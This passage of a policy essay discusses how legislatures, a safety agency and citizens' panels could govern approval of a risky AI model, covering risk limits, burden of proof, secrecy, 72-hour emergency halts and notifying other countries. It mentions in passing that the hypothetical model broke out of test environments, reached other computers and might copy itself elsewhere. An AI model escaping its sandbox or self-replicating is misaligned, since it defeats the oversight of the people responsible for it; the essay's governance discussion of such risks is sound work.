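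| Who can stop or reverse it? | A safety agency, under a law that the legislature can change | Individual decisions | The details of a halt, for a few days |
| Who answers for error? | Whoever made that part of the decision | Investigating the cause | Personal and dangerous details |

Elected politicians have to set the aim, because better medicine, profit and a lead over China are very different reasons for accepting a danger. If the law mentions only medicine, the agency can't justify approving the AI model by arguing that a rival may build one. A legislature might decide that national advantage counts too, but it should have to vote for that. The agency should not have the job of promoting the technology it oversees, which was the mistake with the joint committee and Fukushima's regulator.

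A citizens' panel could discuss how much risk is acceptable before any company has applied, when less money depends on the answer. If the legislature then set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for each model, 20 models in use could together pose a risk of about 1 in 500 a year. It would therefore be safer to limit the total risk and let the agency divide it among the models.

The limit also doesn't settle this case, because the evaluators' estimates range from a tenth of the limit to ten times the limit. If the law makes the company prove that the model is safe enough, staff cannot use it until better evidence arrives. If the agency has to prove that it is too dangerous, staff can start using it in March. The law should specify who gets the benefit of the doubt, because that is as much a value judgement as the limit itself.

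Experts can turn the limit into tests, but testing can't easily rule out rare failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and the attempts have to resemble real use. The agency would therefore also need some blunter rules, such as refusing any model that has recently broken out of a test environment.

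The agency, independent evaluators and a small group of legislators from both parties need to see the questions about viruses and learn how the model reached the other computers, but most people do not. The public needs to know that the model exists, what the company wants to do with it, how wide the range of estimates is, how each member of the agency's board voted and what kinds of information the agency is withholding. Each secret should have an expiry date, and someone outside the agency should decide whether to extend it.

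Sagar's worry about secret committees still applies to those legislators. If five of the nine belong to the governing party, they could vote to suppress a warning. A rule that any three members can take a dispute to a judge would guarantee the minority a hearing without letting it release whatever information it liked. Fixed terms would give members less time to become advocates for what they oversee. Members should also report to the whole legislature every year from the start.

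The company needs an answer before March, because use by its own staff counts as deployment. The agency can decide if the legislature can change the agency's powers, much as the British embryo authority licenses laboratories under an Act of Parliament. Ministers could propose a new limit for all models but could not tell the agency what to do about this one. In the United States, this protection from political instructions would be weaker, since the Supreme Court's ruling in June makes it easier for a president to dismiss an agency's leaders. Published reasons and a right to go to court would matter more there.

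A company can reverse a decision to sell access to a model that runs on its own computers by switching the model off. No one can recall a model file that thousands of people have downloaded, so publishing the file should require a stricter test than selling access.

If the model causes harm, an inquiry must be able to tell whose mistake it was. Legislators answer to voters if they set the limit too loosely. The agency's board answers to the legislature if it misread the evidence, and the company answers in court if it hid evidence. A list like this could have helped Herceptin patients. But it does little good after a catastrophe, so the same people should also have to explain near misses, including the model's two break-ins.

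Existing evaluators could do much of the technical work in this scheme, but they currently have neither a limit set by somebody elected nor the power to make a company wait.

### When there is no time to ask

Some decisions can't wait for a board meeting, such as how to respond if the model starts copying itself to other companies' computers. The legislature could let a duty officer at the agency order a 72-hour halt. The board would then have to confirm the halt, which would lapse after 30 days unless the agency published its reasons and a court found them adequate.

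The law should also specify how readily to use this power. If 99 of every 100 halts are false alarms and each halt costs $20 million, society pays about $2 billion for every real emergency it stops. That is a low price for preventing an emergency that could kill thousands of people, but a high one for keeping some websites online.

It is safer to give experts the power to halt a model than the power to act, as with a veto over a nuclear first strike, though switching a model off could disrupt a hospital that relies on it. The authority to switch off a model should not include the authority to attack computers in another country to stop a model there, because that is a different kind of decision.

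### People outside the border

The model could also kill people who have no vote in the country that approves it. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty, is a partial precedent. Under it, governments must tell other countries about projects, including nuclear plants, that could do them serious environmental harm. People in those countries can comment before the decision but cannot veto it. In 2016 a committee that monitors the treaty found that Britain had failed to notify other countries properly about its Hinkley Point C reactors, but construction continued. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

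AI makes notification harder, because nearly every country could be affected and evidence shared with 190 governments would not stay secret. The agency could send every government the summary it publishes at home, and let testing institutes in a few countries examine the confidential evidence and publish any disagreement. Foreign governments would also have some power, since they could stop the company from selling the model to their citizens, but this would not protect them from a model that the company's staff use in its home country.

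Citizens' panels could also include people from different countries. The Living Library's *global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* lists several options, including linked discussions around the world. In a panel of 40 that matched the world's population, about 14 members would come from India and China and one or two from the United States. American legislators probably wouldn't let such a group decide anything, but they could ask it how much risk people elsewhere are willing to bear for a model built in California. They could then publish the answer before they vote on the limit.
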